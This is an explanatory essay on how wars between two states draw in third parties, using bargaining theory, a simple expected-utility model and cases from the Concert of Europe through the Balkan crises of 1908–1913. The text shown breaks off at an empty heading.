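# How wars between two states spread to others through alliances, borders and opportunity

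## Why a third state joins a war between two others

A war expands when new parties join it. Most wars never expand, and many stay dyadic, meaning fought by only two parties. Liebel (2012), in *Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion*, reports that 26 of the 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 expanded. Those 26 killed an average of 1,077,215 soldiers each and lasted an average of 552 days, compared with 59,033 soldiers and 358 days for the rest. The two world wars account for nearly nine-tenths of the deaths in the wars that expanded, but the other 24 still averaged about 140,000 deaths each, more than twice the average for wars that did not expand.

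A joiner is a state that enters a war after it has begun. Scholars differ on when a state counts as having joined. In Correlates of War, the dataset behind most statistical work on the subject, a state joins when it either declares war or enters combat. Liebel requires a battle, which puts Brazil's entry into the Second World War in 1944, when its troops fought in Italy, rather than in August 1942, when it declared war on Germany and Italy. Contagion is a broader term for any process by which one war makes another state's entry, or another war, more likely. Many scholars call this "diffusion", but Liebel finds that word too loose because it has been used for more states entering the same war, new wars set off by an earlier one, and fighting that spreads over a larger area.

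Escalation is a rise in the violence or the aims of those already fighting. Siverson and Starr, in *The Diffusion of War*, treat the spread of a war to new states as a kind of escalation, but either can happen without the other. Iran and Iraq took immense casualties in the 1980s in a war that stayed between the two of them. The Chincha Islands War of 1865–66 was far smaller, yet it spread when Peru joined Chile against Spain.

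Many states join a war because of a commitment, which is a public or secret promise about what one state will do if another is attacked or goes to war. The most familiar kind is the defence pact, a treaty that promises military help to any member that is attacked.

### Why states fight at all

Joining a war is a decision to fight, and explanations of such decisions usually start with the bargaining account of war, which the political scientist Fearon (1995) put in its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so both should prefer some settlement to it. In Fearon's illustration, two players can divide $100 or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of 100, less 20), so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. Wars still happen,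 mainly for two reasons. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and they have reasons to bluff, so one can misjudge what the other will accept. Second, they can face a commitment problem, in which both see a good bargain but cannot trust it. For example, a rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Fearon allowed for a third cause, an issue that nobody can divide, but found it less convincing, and Powell (2006) argued that it is really a commitment problem too.

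Scholars disagree about whether the theory that explains why wars start also explains why other states join them. Shirkey, in *Which Wars Spread?*, treats joining as another breakdown in bargaining, between an outsider and one of the belligerents. John Vasquez traces the spread of the First World War through six processes of contagion, and Shirkey counts him among those who think the outbreak and spread of war need separate theories. But Wolford, reviewing Vasquez's *Contagion and War*, concluded from its evidence that much the same causes brought the first and last states into that war.

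Vasquez held that Belgium's decision to fight Germany in 1914 directly contradicts the bargaining account. Wolford replies that Germany could easily have broken its promise of restitution once its army held Belgian territory, so Belgium had no offer it could trust. That reply seems fair, and it makes Belgium's entry a clear example of a commitment problem.

Fearon's guarantee that some settlement is better for both sides than war applies only to disputes between two states. Gallop (2016) modelled a dispute among three states, each with its own preferred outcome, military strength and losses from war, and showed that a third state can make war unavoidable even when none of them has private information.

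### The joining decision as a sum

Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita, in *National Decisions to Enter War*, a teaching module, give a government three options: join the stronger side, join the weaker side or stay neutral. The government picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A stripped-down version of that reasoning is enough to show how wars spread. A state joins when

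(change in its side's chance of winning × value of that outcome) + cost of breaking a promise > cost of fighting

The value of the outcome is how much better off the state would be if its side won than if it lost. The harm from breaking a promise is on the left because a state with a treaty suffers it by staying out.

Suppose that A and B are at war and C wants A to win. A has a 0.4 chance of winning alone and a 0.6 chance with C's help. C values A's victory at 100 and the harm it would suffer from fighting at 22. Joining the war has an expected benefit to C of 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 22, so C stays out. Now suppose C has a treaty with A, and breaking it would do C harm of 5 by damaging its reputation or its allies' trust. Joining also avoids that harm, so the benefit rises to 25 and C goes to war.

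Any breach cost above 2 would have been enough to bring C into the war. But a treaty this weak changes the decision only of a state that is already close to joining. If C could shift the odds by only 0.05, then under the same treaty it would gain 10 by joining and lose 22, so it would stay out.

Most states are far from the threshold for joining a war, because they could hardly affect the result and do not much care about it. When Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita tested their model in 1979, they counted as joiners only states that entered in a war's first two months. Liebel reports that this gave them 44 joiners in 2,167 cases, or about 2 percent. The model did best on states with an ally at war in the years after 1945, where it was wrong about only 14 of 144 cases. Its accuracy is hard to judge, because predicting neutrality for every state would have been right 98 percent of the time across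 the full sample.

Liebel objects that researchers have usually calculated such a sum from pre-war figures, which cannot explain why a state that stayed out on the first day enters two years later. Most entries come late. In Shirkey's data, only 27 of 99 came within 30 days of a war's start. The terms of the sum must therefore change during the war. China stayed out of the Korean War in June 1950. After the landing at Incheon in September, United Nations forces drove north across the 38th parallel towards the Chinese border, and by 25 October Chinese troops were fighting them. China was no stronger than it had been in June, but it now had far more to lose from a North Korean defeat.

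### How one entry changes the sum for the next state

Suppose A has 4 units of strength, B has 6 and C would bring 5. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the field, A's chance of winning is 4/10 alone and 9/15 with C, the same 0.4 and 0.6 as before.

A larger power, D, has 10 units and would like B to win. D also values the outcome at 100 and would also lose 22 by fighting, and it has no treaty with anyone. If C stays out, B has a 0.6 chance of winning. D could raise that to 16/20, or 0.8, but the gain is worth only 20, so D stays out. If C enters, B's chance falls to 0.4. D could then raise it to 16/25, or 0.64, a gain worth 24, so D enters. C's entry therefore brings in an opponent that would otherwise have stayed out.

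C's entry can also deter D, which would now have another enemy to fight. If that adds 3 to D's costs, they come to 25 against a stake of 24, and D stays out. Whether the war spreads at this point depends on whether C's entry raises D's stake more than it raises D's costs.

C can make the same calculation. If D follows C into the war, A's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 9/25, or 0.36, so C loses 22 by fighting and leaves its ally worse off. If q is the probability that D follows, the left side of C's condition for entry, including the treaty, is 25 − 24q, which exceeds 22 only when q is below one in eight. C therefore stays out if it sees even a modest chance that D will follow, and the war remains between two states. If C thinks D is bluffing, it enters, and four states may end up fighting.

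Some states join a war even though they hardly care who wins. Powell, in *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, gives a third party two motives besides its preference between the sides: a reward for being on the winning side, and a payoff, positive or negative, that continues for as long as the fighting lasts. Suppose E is too weak to affect the odds, would gain spoils worth 40 if it fought on the winning side, and would lose 20 by taking part. When A's chance of winning is 0.4, E can expect spoils of 16 from joining A, so it waits. When C has joined A and raised that chance to 0.6, E can expect 24, so it joins them. C's entry, which drew D in against A, can therefore also draw E in on A's side.

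### Alliance, contiguity and opportunity

These examples contain the main routes by which wars reach other states. An alliance works chiefly through the cost of breaking a promise. Contiguity, the sharing of a land border or closeness across a short stretch of water, works through nearly everything else. A neighbour can bring its army to bear cheaply, so it moves the odds more and pays less to do it, and it has more to fear from the result. Siverson and Starr (1990), in *Opportunity, willingness, and the diffusion of war*, compared states at peace according to whether they had neighbours or allies at war. They found that both kinds of exposure made entry substantially more likely, particularly in combination. That is what the sum would predict, since a treaty and a border can together carry a state over a line that neither would get it across alone. (Their "opportunity" means the ability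 to act, which a border supplies, and has nothing to do with greed.)

Some states join a war opportunistically, mainly for territory or other spoils that the war has put within reach. Germany rewarded Hungary with territory for taking its side in the Second World War. Shirkey argues that wars arising from commitment problems offer most to such joiners. A state that fights because it cannot trust any settlement tends to want its enemy crippled, which makes for a long war with large aims. Such a war frightens bystanders and gives the belligerents reason to reward states that help them. Shirkey found support for this in the Correlates of War data, using pre-war shifts in the relative power of the first belligerents as an indirect measure of commitment problems. There are clear exceptions. The Iran–Iraq War and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 arose from commitment problems but drew in no other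 states, while the Gulf War of 1990–91 had other main causes and drew in many.

Trade also gives a third state a reason to care who wins. When Haiti and the Dominican Republic quarrelled in 1963, the United States, Britain and Canada threatened force against Haiti. The United States had taken 81.9 percent of Dominican exports the year before. Aydin, in *Choosing Sides*, uses this episode to introduce a study of military disputes from 1870 to 2001, most of which fell well short of war. In these disputes, states tended to side with their trading partners, but those with important trade on both sides tended to stay out. A state that would lose from either side's defeat puts little value on either side's victory, so its ties help to keep the conflict small.

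### How expected joiners can prevent the first war

The discussion so far has assumed that A and B are already at war. Before the fighting, they are disputing something worth 100, of which A holds 55 and B holds 45. Each would lose 8 by fighting.

A and B avoid war if everyone knows what C will do, but the terms of peace depend on C's choice. If C will stay out, war is worth 60 − 8 = 52 to B, more than it holds. B can then credibly threaten to attack, and A does best to concede part of what it has, since it would get only 32 from fighting. If C will fight for A, war is worth only 32 to B, so B does not attack. A has no reason to attack either, because war would bring it 52 and it already has 55.

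A and B may disagree about whether C will fight. If A is sure that its ally C will join it, A will accept no less than 52 of the 100. If B is sure that C will stay out, B will also accept no less than 52, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon lists the intentions of third states among the things governments have private information about. A and B cannot easily resolve their disagreement by talking, because A gains from claiming C's support whether or not it has it.

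A treaty can settle the doubt about whether C will join, if it is public and carries a heavy penalty for breaking it. The penalty of 5 that would bring C into the war then also deters B from starting it. Smith (1997) reached this conclusion from a formal model in *Extended deterrence and alliance formation*. In the model, an alliance mainly makes an ally more likely to intervene, and a defensive alliance deters attack because other states can see this. If the treaty is secret, C has the same reason to fight but B doesn't know it, so B attacks as if C were neutral and C joins the war.

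Critics often object that defence pacts make the protected state reckless. In the example, C's backing raises the least that A will accept from 32 to 52. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, accept that allies take risks whose full consequences they do not bear, but show that this tendency can produce deterrence and avoid war. A can safely hold out for more if B expects C to fight, but is in great danger otherwise.

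All this makes the historical record hard to interpret. It omits wars that a pact prevented but includes those that a pact failed to prevent, which an ally may then have joined. Governments also tend to start wars that they expect to keep small. Russia had this expectation before the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain and France fought against it. Researchers can still use the history since 1815 to test when ties between states spread a war and when they contain it. If the arithmetic is right, the number of ties should matter less than whether an attacker knows of them and takes them seriously before the war starts, and whether they are with one side or both.

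## How European wars were kept local, 1815 to 1907

The great powers of nineteenth-century Europe were Britain, France, Austria, Russia and Prussia, which became the core of a united Germany in 1871. They fought several wars against one another between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and the general war of 1914, but at least two of them stayed out of each war. Diplomats tried to localize these wars, which meant using diplomacy, neutrality or the restraint of allies to keep other states out. They relied on joint conferences, guarantees of neutrality for small countries, and buffer states, which lie between two rivals and keep their armies apart.

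### The Concert of Europe

The Concert of Europe was the great powers' practice of settling European questions together. It began with the alliance that Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed in November 1815, and they admitted France in 1818. Its sixth article committed them to meet at fixed periods, consult on their common interests and consider measures for keeping the peace in Europe. This obliged them only to talk, but Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, finds a stronger rule behind the treaties of these years: no power should change the map of Europe without the others' consent, or at least without consulting them.

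The Concert had no staff and almost no written procedure. Monarchs or foreign ministers attended the grandest meetings, the congresses. At the more common conferences, each power was represented by its ambassador in the host's capital. Lascurettes counts 26 meetings of both kinds, from the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 to the London conference on the Balkans in 1912–13. No power had a formal veto, so the others could press a lone objector to give way, as they pressed Prussia to drop its claim to all of Saxony in 1815. The powers also took care not to humiliate one another. For example, a great power could expect the others not to invite a smaller state that was its enemy.

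The London conference of 1830–32 was one of the Concert's successes. The Belgians had revolted against the Dutch king, who ruled them under the settlement of 1815. France sympathised with the rebels, while Austria, Prussia and Russia disliked revolutions and at first opposed Belgian independence. The five powers nevertheless agreed on an independent Belgian monarchy. When the Dutch invaded in August 1831, a French army drove them out, then went home after Britain insisted.

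A power that held back in this way could expect the others to do the same when they had a chance to gain. It also kept their goodwill for questions it cared about more. In an agreement on Greek independence in the 1820s, each power involved gave up any claim to territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights in Greece. Russia, which had the most to gain from the decline of the Ottoman Empire, repeatedly took less than it might have.

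Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, explains the same restraint without assuming goodwill, by arguing that powers held back because they were either satisfied or deterred. In this account, the settlement of 1815 gave the strongest powers roughly what their strength could have won them, so they had little reason to upset it. Any large change would also have hurt enough other powers to make their resistance credible.

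The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice. In 1841 the French king, Louis Philippe, abandoned his country's ambitions in Egypt and said that all the great powers were responsible for Europe's equilibrium. Lascurettes takes this as an example of restraint. But the other four powers had by then combined against the Egyptian ruler whom France was backing, so Louis Philippe may have said this only because France was outnumbered.

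### Belgium and guaranteed neutrality

A guarantee of neutrality is meant to keep a country out of other states' wars. The five powers gave Belgium one in a treaty of 19 April 1839. Hansard (1914), the record of Britain's Parliament, includes an official translation of the main clauses. The treaty made Belgium "an independent and perpetually neutral State" and required it to observe that neutrality towards everyone. The powers guaranteed these terms.

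The clauses did not specify what a guarantor had to do if somebody invaded. Sir Henry Bulwer, a former diplomat, told the House of Commons in July 1870 that each power was bound separately, even if all the others failed in their duty. The prime minister, William Gladstone, disagreed in August, saying that whether a guarantee bound a state could depend on the state's position when the time came to act. An invader could therefore reasonably doubt that Britain would fight.

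The doubt mattered because France and Prussia had gone to war in July. Both had promised to respect Belgian neutrality, but each considered itself released if the other violated it, which Gladstone saw as a weakness in their promises. A general who expected the enemy to march through Belgium would have a reason to get there first. The two might also act together, since a draft secret treaty between them that affected Belgium had just come to light.

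On 30 July Britain offered both belligerents the same agreement. Prussia signed on 9 August and France on 11 August. The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia* describes the agreement in its preamble as an addition to the treaty of 1839, which stayed in force. If French armies violated Belgian neutrality, Britain and Prussia would defend Belgium together. Britain would use its army and navy there but had no duty to fight anywhere else. The agreement would last until twelve months after the peace. The French version was the same with the names reversed.

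These treaties removed the reason to enter Belgium first, because Britain would then join the other side. They also made Britain's threat easier to believe. As Gladstone pointed out, Britain might have had to defend Belgium alone under the treaty of 1839, but now it could count on one of the two largest armies in the field.

The critics also raised reasonable objections. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the opposition, doubted that Britain could fight beside one belligerent in Belgium and stay out of the rest of the war. Another member, Osborne, asked what would happen if both sides invaded. Gladstone could only answer that he relied on their good faith.

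The treaties were never tested. In September the Prussians trapped a French army at Sedan, a few miles from the Belgian frontier, and it surrendered without trying to fight its way across Belgium. The treaties probably helped keep the war out of Belgium, though it is hard to say how much. One of their supporters in Parliament remarked that Belgium had never had reason to fear Prussia. France was soon too weak to invade anyone. The 1839 guarantee alone did not stop Germany from invading Belgium in 1914.

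### Buffer states

The peacemakers of 1815 also tried to separate the great powers with states that were too weak to threaten their neighbours but strong enough to discourage conquest. Lascurettes counts Switzerland, the United Kingdom of the Netherlands and the German Confederation, a loose league that included Austria and Prussia, among the successes. Britain and Russia applied the idea in Asia in 1907. They divided Persia into a Russian zone, a British zone and a neutral strip between them, and Russia agreed to treat Afghanistan as outside its sphere of influence.

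Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence. The reason is the same commitment problem that also causes wars. Each rival may prefer the buffer to survive, but neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone, so each is tempted to take it before the other does.

Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, unsigned study notes on the article, summarizes Fazal's method and results. Fazal started from the Correlates of War list of states and counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another. By that definition, 50 of 202 states died after 1816, 35 of them violently. A buffer was a state lying between two long-standing rivals, unless an ocean separated them; Poland, Belgium and Korea all qualified. Fazal then used a survival model,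 which medical researchers use to compare patients' risk of dying, and allowed for each state's power and alliances. In any year, a buffer was about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently, and about 3.1 times as likely to die by any means. Neither power nor alliances made a clear difference to violent deaths. After 1945, the risk of violent death fell to about 6 percent of its earlier level.

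*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (Lemke 2025) tested Fazal's explanation of why buffers die against the alternative that they die because rivals quarrel over land, which tends to happen where buffers are. Using a wider definition of the state, it found strong support for Fazal and none for the alternative. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) had found that involvement in a territorial dispute was itself a reliable predictor of state death. Lemke also found that buffers lose more of their wars.

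These studies measured whether the state in the middle survived, so they don't settle whether buffers make war between their neighbours less likely. They do imply that a buffer needs something besides its position to protect it. In a later book, *State Death*, Fazal allows for rare exceptions where something limits the neighbours' resources or their incentive to invade. In Britain's treaties of 1870, for example, an outsider threatened the two rivals with a penalty that they could not credibly impose on themselves.

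### Five wars and the states that might have joined

| War | First belligerents | Others that fought | Main states that stayed out | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean, 1853–56 | Russia; Ottoman Empire | Britain and France (1854), Piedmont-Sardinia (1855) | Austria, Prussia, Sweden | Over two years |
| Italian, 1859 | Austria; Piedmont-Sardinia | France | Prussia, Russia, Britain | About ten weeks |
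| Danish, 1864 | Austria and Prussia; Denmark | None | Britain, France, Russia, Sweden | Under six months, with a truce |
| Austro-Prussian, 1866 | Austria; Prussia | Italy, most smaller German states | France, Russia, Britain | About seven weeks |
| Franco-Prussian, 1870–71 | France; Prussia and its north German partners | South German states | Austria-Hungary, Italy, Russia, Britain | About six months |

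**The Crimean War** spread furthest. A conference at Vienna in 1853 produced a compromise between Russia and the Ottomans, but the compromise failed, and Britain and France entered the war in March 1854 to stop Russia from dominating the Ottoman Empire. Piedmont-Sardinia, a kingdom in northern Italy, had no quarrel with Russia but sent about 15,000 soldiers in 1855 because it wanted the western powers' friendship against Austria. It gained a seat at the peace congress but no land.

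Haldi (2003) argues in *Why Wars Widen* that wars are most likely to spread when their effects are limited, and uses the Crimean War as one of the cases. Piedmont-Sardinia fits this well, since it risked only a small army, far from home, when it joined the war. Austria, which had a long border with Russia and much more to lose, never fought. Its threats to do so still helped to get Russian troops out of the Danubian principalities (in what is now Romania) and later to end the war.

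Before **the war of 1859**, Napoleon III of France secretly agreed to help Piedmont-Sardinia drive Austria out of northern Italy, provided that Austria could be made to look like the aggressor. Austria then sent Piedmont an ultimatum and invaded. Russia, still angry at Austria's conduct in the Crimean War, had promised France friendly neutrality. Prussia was the state most likely to join, and it was mobilizing on the Rhine when Napoleon made peace in July, before Austria had been driven out completely. The war's shortness helped keep it local, but it was short partly because Napoleon feared it would spread.

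**The Danish war** is the clearest failure of conference diplomacy. The powers had agreed in London in 1852 to uphold Denmark's claim to the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. Prussia and Austria invaded anyway in February 1864. A second London conference brought a truce but no settlement, and the fighting resumed. Britain had hinted that Denmark would not stand alone, but it had no large army and could not get France to act with it. Denmark lost because the powers strong enough to save it did not care enough to intervene.

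Before Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, made an alliance with Italy and encouraged Napoleon III to think that France would be rewarded for staying neutral. Napoleon expected a long war in which he could set his terms. Instead, Prussia crushed the main Austrian army at Königgrätz on 3 July, within three weeks of the start. Wawro writes in *Causes of the Franco-Prussian War* that the battle lifted Prussia to the top rank of the powers "in a matter of days". Bismarck then took no land from Austria itself, so that it would make peace before France could interfere. This war is the best evidence that speed helped keep wars local, but it also destroyed the German Confederation, the buffer on which the peacemakers of 1815 had most relied.

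In 1870 the south German states of Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg fought beside Prussia against France under defensive treaties they had signed four years earlier. France hoped for help from Austria-Hungary and Italy, but both waited to see how the first battles went. Austria-Hungary also feared a Russian attack if it joined. The French lost battle after battle in August, and neither country joined the war.

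Shirkey, in *Is This a Private Fight or Can Anybody Join?*, argues that states that join a war late are reacting to events they did not foresee, and he includes the Franco-Prussian War among his cases. France did unexpectedly badly in 1870, which gave its potential allies a reason to stay out. The speed of events explains only why they stayed out in the first weeks. The fighting went on until January 1871, and still no other state joined, because by then the only side that needed help was losing.

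### What kept these wars local?

The case for the Concert rests mainly on the years before 1853, when no two great powers fought each other in Europe. Lascurettes adds that no European state lost its independence between 1815 and 1859. This is a strong record of preventing wars, but much weaker evidence that the Concert could contain them once they had started. Most of the wars that stayed local came after the Crimean War, when the Concert was already weak. Lascurettes regards the Crimean War as a symptom of the Concert's decline, which he traces to the revolutions of 1848 and to new leaders who had to answer to their publics.

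The Concert still settled some disputes in these years. In 1867 a conference in London ended a dangerous dispute over Luxembourg by making the country neutral. During the Franco-Prussian War, Russia announced that it would no longer keep its warships out of the Black Sea, as the peace of 1856 required. Such opportunism can spread a war, but a conference in 1871 settled the matter by accepting the change.

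The powers also still had some respect for the old rules. Goettlich (2025) points out in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that they protested at Prussia's conquests in 1864 and 1871, and that Bismarck annexed Alsace-Lorraine only after making sure that France had attacked first. But the protests reversed nothing, and no power went to war over either conquest.

The evidence is therefore better that the wars of 1859 to 1871 stayed local because they were short and because outside powers had their own reasons to stay out, although five wars are too few to separate the two explanations. Those reasons came partly from the Crimean War, which left Russia with no wish to rescue Austria and strong reasons to want the settlement of 1856 undone. Diplomacy also mattered, but governments that wanted to fight conducted much of it. Bismarck had Austria as a partner against Denmark, Italy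 as a partner against Austria, and Russia's goodwill when he faced France. He kept his wars small by dealing one at a time with the states most likely to join, which he could do only while they had few binding promises to one another.

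## Why the Balkan crises of 1908 to 1913 did not become a general war

By 1908 the great powers had made many more binding promises to one another than during the wars of 1859 to 1871. Germany and Austria-Hungary had agreed in 1879 to help each other against a Russian attack. Italy joined them in the Triple Alliance of 1882, mainly for protection against France. France and Russia had been allies since 1894, and each promised to fight if Germany attacked the other. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but promised neither country military help. Over the next six years, six crises in or near the Balkans could have led the powers to fight under these alliances, but none did.

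The alliance promises covered only defence, so a government that did not want to fight could say that its ally had provoked the attack. According to Kronenbitter's *Alliance System 1914* (2019), Bismarck held that Germany had to help Austria-Hungary only if the Russian attack was "unprovoked" and Vienna had cleared its own actions with Berlin first.

### Bosnia and Libya

In October 1908, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had occupied since 1878 but which still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Russia's foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, had privately agreed to this in return for Austrian help in opening the Black Sea straits to Russian warships, but Britain would not accept the change to the straits and Izvolsky got nothing. Serbia, which hoped to rule Bosnia's many Serbs, called up troops and looked to Russia for support.

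Russia had no treaty with Serbia, and its army had not recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905. France told the Russians that it did not regard Bosnia as a reason for war. Germany promised Austria-Hungary more than their treaty required. In January 1909 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wrote to his Austrian counterpart that if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia and Russia mobilized in response, Germany would mobilize too. In March Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation without conditions. Russia accepted, and Serbia, now alone, gave way a week later.

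Italy attacked Ottoman Libya in September 1911. The Ottomans had no ally, and the Triple Alliance did not oblige anyone to help Italy in a war it had started. Kronenbitter notes that Italy could count on the other powers' support, or at least their acquiescence. The war risked spreading if Italy took it into the Ottoman Balkans, because Austria-Hungary would object. The Austrian foreign minister, Alois von Aehrenthal, warned Italy against this. He also resisted the army's chief of staff, who wanted to attack Italy while it was fighting the Ottomans.

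Aehrenthal could not stop the Balkan states from noticing how weak the Ottomans were. In March 1912, while the fighting with Italy continued, Serbia and Bulgaria made an alliance with Russian help, and Greece and Montenegro soon joined through separate agreements. Richard Hall's *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (1914-1918-Online, 2014) says Russia intended this Balkan League to block Austria-Hungary. The members wanted to use it to seize the Ottoman Empire's remaining land in Europe. This is a clear case of contagion between wars, since Italy's attack made a second attack more attractive to states with no interest in Libya.

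### The First Balkan War and the London conference

On 8 October 1912 Austria-Hungary and Russia warned the Balkan League, on behalf of all the great powers, that they would allow no change to the region's borders. Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire the same day. By early December the Ottomans held little in Europe except three besieged towns, the Gallipoli peninsula and the approaches to Constantinople.

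The most dangerous dispute was over a Serbian port on the Adriatic. Serbian troops had marched across Albania to the coast, and Austria-Hungary refused to let Serbia keep any of it. Austria-Hungary called up reservists near the Serbian and Russian borders, while Russia kept in service several hundred thousand conscripts who were due to go home. In late November the Russian war minister won the tsar's approval to mobilize the districts facing Austria-Hungary. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister, objected that this would mean war with Germany as well and, by his own account, talked the tsar out of it.

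The military convention between France and Russia had a stricter rule than the other treaties. If any member of the Triple Alliance mobilized, both countries were to mobilize all their forces at once, "without previous agreement being necessary". Read literally, this rule might have applied as soon as Austria-Hungary called up its reservists, but France and Russia used their judgement and neither mobilized.

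Germany at first encouraged Austria-Hungary. John Röhl, a biographer of the German emperor Wilhelm II, argued in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) that historians have underestimated how close general war came in these weeks and therefore overrated the stability of the system. By his account, Germany withdrew its support for an Austrian war three days after a British warning reached Wilhelm on 8 December.

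The ambassadors of the six great powers (now including Italy) began meeting in London on 17 December, chaired by Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. They soon agreed that Albania should govern itself and that Serbia should have "commercial access to the Adriatic" (quoted in *The Immediate Causes of the Great War*), meaning that it could trade through a port it did not own. Serbia had little choice and promised on 20 December to accept whatever the powers decided, according to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*. Austria-Hungary also had reason to settle, since its mobilization had cost 200 million crowns by the end of the year. The conference met 63 times. In March 1913 Austria-Hungary and Russia agreed to reduce the forces facing each other.

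A dispute over Scutari, a largely Albanian town that Montenegro was besieging with Serbian help, nearly undid this work. Austria-Hungary insisted that the town go to Albania. Russia agreed after Austria-Hungary conceded other places to Serbia, and the powers sent warships to enforce the decision. Serbia withdrew its troops, but Montenegro took the town on 22 April. Austria-Hungary then prepared to attack, alone if necessary. Russia would not fight for Montenegro's claim, and the Montenegrins left on 5 May. Hall credits the international fleet with forcing them out. Many in Vienna credited Austria-Hungary's threat to attack, and their view had more influence on later events.

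### Bulgaria's defeat and the ultimatum to Serbia

Serbia, shut out of Albania, wanted to keep more of Macedonia in compensation. Bulgaria had fought the main Ottoman army and expected most of Macedonia as its reward. The 1912 alliance made Russia the arbiter of such disputes, but Russia's attempts to mediate failed. On the night of 29–30 June 1913 Bulgarian troops attacked their former allies.

Serbia and Greece drove the Bulgarians back, and then Romania and the Ottoman Empire invaded Bulgaria from the north and south-east. Both invasions were largely opportunistic, since the Bulgarian army was fully engaged elsewhere and either country could join the war with few losses. Romania wanted southern Dobruja, a strip of land by the Black Sea, and the Ottomans wanted Adrianople, a city they had just lost. Bulgaria gave in and lost most of Macedonia in the peace of 10 August.

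Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia to save Bulgaria, but Germany and Italy refused to back it. Helping Bulgaria would also have set Austria-Hungary against Romania, its secret ally in the Triple Alliance. Russia did not rescue Bulgaria either. No great power fought in the two Balkan wars, although by Hall's figures the armies involved lost nearly 240,000 men.

On 18 October 1913 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to remove its remaining troops from Albania, without first asking the other powers to meet. Germany supported the demand. Russia advised Serbia to comply because Serbia was plainly violating what the powers had decided in London. The troops left within the week.

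### Four explanations

Russia's military weakness explains well why there was no general war in 1909. It explains less about 1912, when the army had recovered enough for the war minister and the tsar to consider mobilizing against Austria-Hungary. It also cannot explain why Austria-Hungary accepted a conference that winter or stayed out of the Balkan war the next summer.

The behaviour of allies fits more of the outcomes. Russia gave way when Germany stood firmly behind Austria-Hungary, in March 1909 and October 1913, and Austria-Hungary did not attack when Germany held back, in December 1912 and July 1913. France refused to support Russia in 1909, and Russia repeatedly refused to support Serbia. The backers on both sides never stayed firm through the same crisis, though they came close in November 1912, when the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, told Russia that France would fight if Germany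 did.

Kronenbitter argues that leaders took greater risks in 1914 because they doubted whether their alliances would hold, and rejects the old view that rigid alliances dragged Europe into war. If so, an ally's refusal to give support could keep the peace in one crisis but make the next more dangerous, because the government left without support would be more willing to take risks to keep its alliance together.

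The evidence that the London conference helped prevent a general war comes from a single winter. The conference allowed Russia to give up Serbia's claim to a port by agreement with the powers as a group, which was easier to defend at home than yielding to an Austrian ultimatum. But by the time it met, Germany had already begun to restrain Austria-Hungary, and no one was willing to fight for Serbia. The historian Sean McMeekin, speaking in Carnegie Council's *July 1914*, called the conference a mixed success because it kept the great powers out but failed to prevent the Second Balkan War. He attributes the result to the calculations of individual statesmen. That seems right about December 1912, although the powers' established habit of meeting gave those statesmen an option they might not otherwise have had.

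Luck may partly explain why none of the six crises ended in general war. If each had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the chance of getting through all six would be 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. At one in four, it would still be about 18 percent. Six peaceful endings are therefore weak evidence of how safe the system was. The risks were not really equal, and most of the danger probably fell in a few weeks of late 1912, when much depended on whether Russia's prime minister could change the tsar's mind.

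The best single explanation is that allies refused to support their partners in a war, though Russia's weakness was also important at the start. The conference helped governments that had already decided against war to agree on terms.

### What had changed by June 1914

Governments drew different lessons from the crises. Grey concluded that the powers could manage another Balkan crisis as they had managed the last, with Britain calling a conference and Germany restraining its ally. Vienna had found that the conference was slow and that threats worked. Williamson (2015), in *The Origins of WWI*, writes that leaders throughout eastern Europe acted more assertively and less cautiously after the Balkan wars, and that the Austrians came to like their own "militant diplomacy". Russia had backed down in 1909 and twice more told Serbia to do so, so Austria-Hungary expected another retreat, but the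 Russians were increasingly unwilling to make one.

Each side also had fewer reliable allies. After its defeat, Bulgaria turned away from Russia, which, as 1914-1918-Online points out, left Serbia as Russia's only ally in the Balkans. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory, and Austria-Hungary was determined to prevent it from growing further. Romania was drifting away from the Triple Alliance, and neither Germany nor Austria-Hungary trusted Italy. Austria-Hungary was therefore Germany's only remaining reliable ally, so refusing to support it had become riskier.

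Meanwhile Germany, France and Russia were enlarging their armies. German generals feared that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to defeat, which gave them the classic motive for preventive war. Stevenson judges in *The Cumulative Breakdown of Peace by 1914* (2020, extracted from a 1997 article) that by 1914 both pairs of allies, Germany with Austria-Hungary and France with Russia, were willing to accept a general war if necessary.

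By the summer of 1914, some of the people who had urged caution were dead or out of office. The tsar dismissed Kokovtsov early that year. Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, had argued against war with Serbia in 1913, and his murder on 28 June 1914 set off the next crisis.

### Did denser ties make the difference?

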